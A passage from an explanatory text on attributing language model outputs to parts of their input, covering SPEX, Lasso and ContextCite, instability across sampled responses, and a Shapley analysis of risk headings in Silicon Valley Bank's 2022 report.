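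SPEX has the same difficulty. In its notation, "any one of ten sentences" becomes 1,024 terms, all tiny except the constant, so SPEX has no large term to find. The 2026 papers on sparsity use a notation that includes "or" combinations, so they can express the same behaviour as a single term. Whether a model counts as sparse therefore depends partly on the method's notation.

Lasso can also give poor attributions when the output depends on many weak cues. Suppose each of 1,000 words adds 0.01 to the output, for a total of 10. With 64 coalitions, the random presence or absence of the other 999 words gives a single word's estimated effect a standard error of about 0.04, four times the true effect. Depending on the penalty, Lasso either sets nearly all the attributions to zero or selects words that happened to be present when the output was high, and those words would change with a new random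 seed.

An explanation full of zeros can also be correct. If a model learned a fact in training and doesn't need the supplied text, ContextCite should score every sentence close to zero, even one that states the fact. One more call to the model, with the whole text removed, can help identify this case. If the response is as likely as before, the model probably didn't need the text. If it is much less likely, repeated evidence or weak cues are a better explanation for the zeros.

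### When the same prompt gives different outputs

Language models usually sample their words from a probability distribution, so two identical calls can produce different texts. For the methods in earlier sections, evaluating every coalition removed the instability between repeated runs. With generated text, this instability can remain because v(S) itself changes between calls.

On question-answering tasks, ContextCite, SPEX and ProxySPEX keep the original response fixed and measure how probable it is under each altered prompt, instead of generating a new response each time. The explanation therefore applies only to that response, and another response to the same prompt could have a different explanation.

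Keeping the response fixed can also hide the source of a statement. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a response that states a man's year of birth and then his age. The age follows from the year of birth, which stays in the response when ContextCite removes the source text. ContextCite may therefore find no source for the age, although the source text supports it.

Kang and colleagues used a similar approach for a puzzle that GPT-4o mini got wrong 92.1% of the time. The puzzle was a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is moving away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The output they explained was the difference between the log-probabilities of "True" and "False", which avoids the randomness of individual answers.

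The alternative is to let the output vary and average the results. Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, asked ChatGPT-5.2 to rate the risks described in companies' annual reports from 0 to 10. The risk sections average 13.5 pages but have only about five headings. With five headings as players, exact Shapley values need 2⁵ = 32 evaluations. The explanation is less detailed, however, since one attribution may cover several pages.

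For Silicon Valley Bank's 2022 report, which has six headings, the full calculation of 64 evaluations was repeated 30 times. Because Shapley values are linear, averaging the attributions from these runs gives the attributions of the average score. The last column shows how far, on average, a heading's rank in a single run was from its rank in the averaged results.

| Heading | Average attribution | 95% interval | Average shift in rank |
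|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 4.04 | 3.92–4.15 | 0 |
| Market and liquidity | 2.75 | 2.65–2.85 | 0 |
| Operational | 1.02 | 0.94–1.10 | 0.97 |
| Legal, compliance and regulatory | 1.01 | 0.93–1.08 | 0.67 |
| Strategic, reputational and other | 0.96 | 0.89–1.03 | 1.03 |
| General | 0.22 | 0.20–0.25 | 0 |

Credit risk ranked first in every run, so one run would have identified it. The three headings with attributions near 1.0 often swapped ranks. The intervals imply that an attribution of about 1.0 varies by roughly 0.2 between runs, so confirming a difference of 0.01 would take thousands of runs. Chen and Guo reasonably conclude that the order of such close values doesn't matter much.

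They also see the high attributions for credit and liquidity as a sign that the method works, because the bank collapsed in March 2023 after losses on its bonds and a run on deposits. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because ChatGPT-5.2 appeared long after the collapse and may have recognised the bank. It also gave the same average score of 10.0 to Wells Fargo, which did not collapse. Since 10 is the top of the scale, even a heading that describes a serious risk may add nothing to the score once the other headings have raised it to 10.
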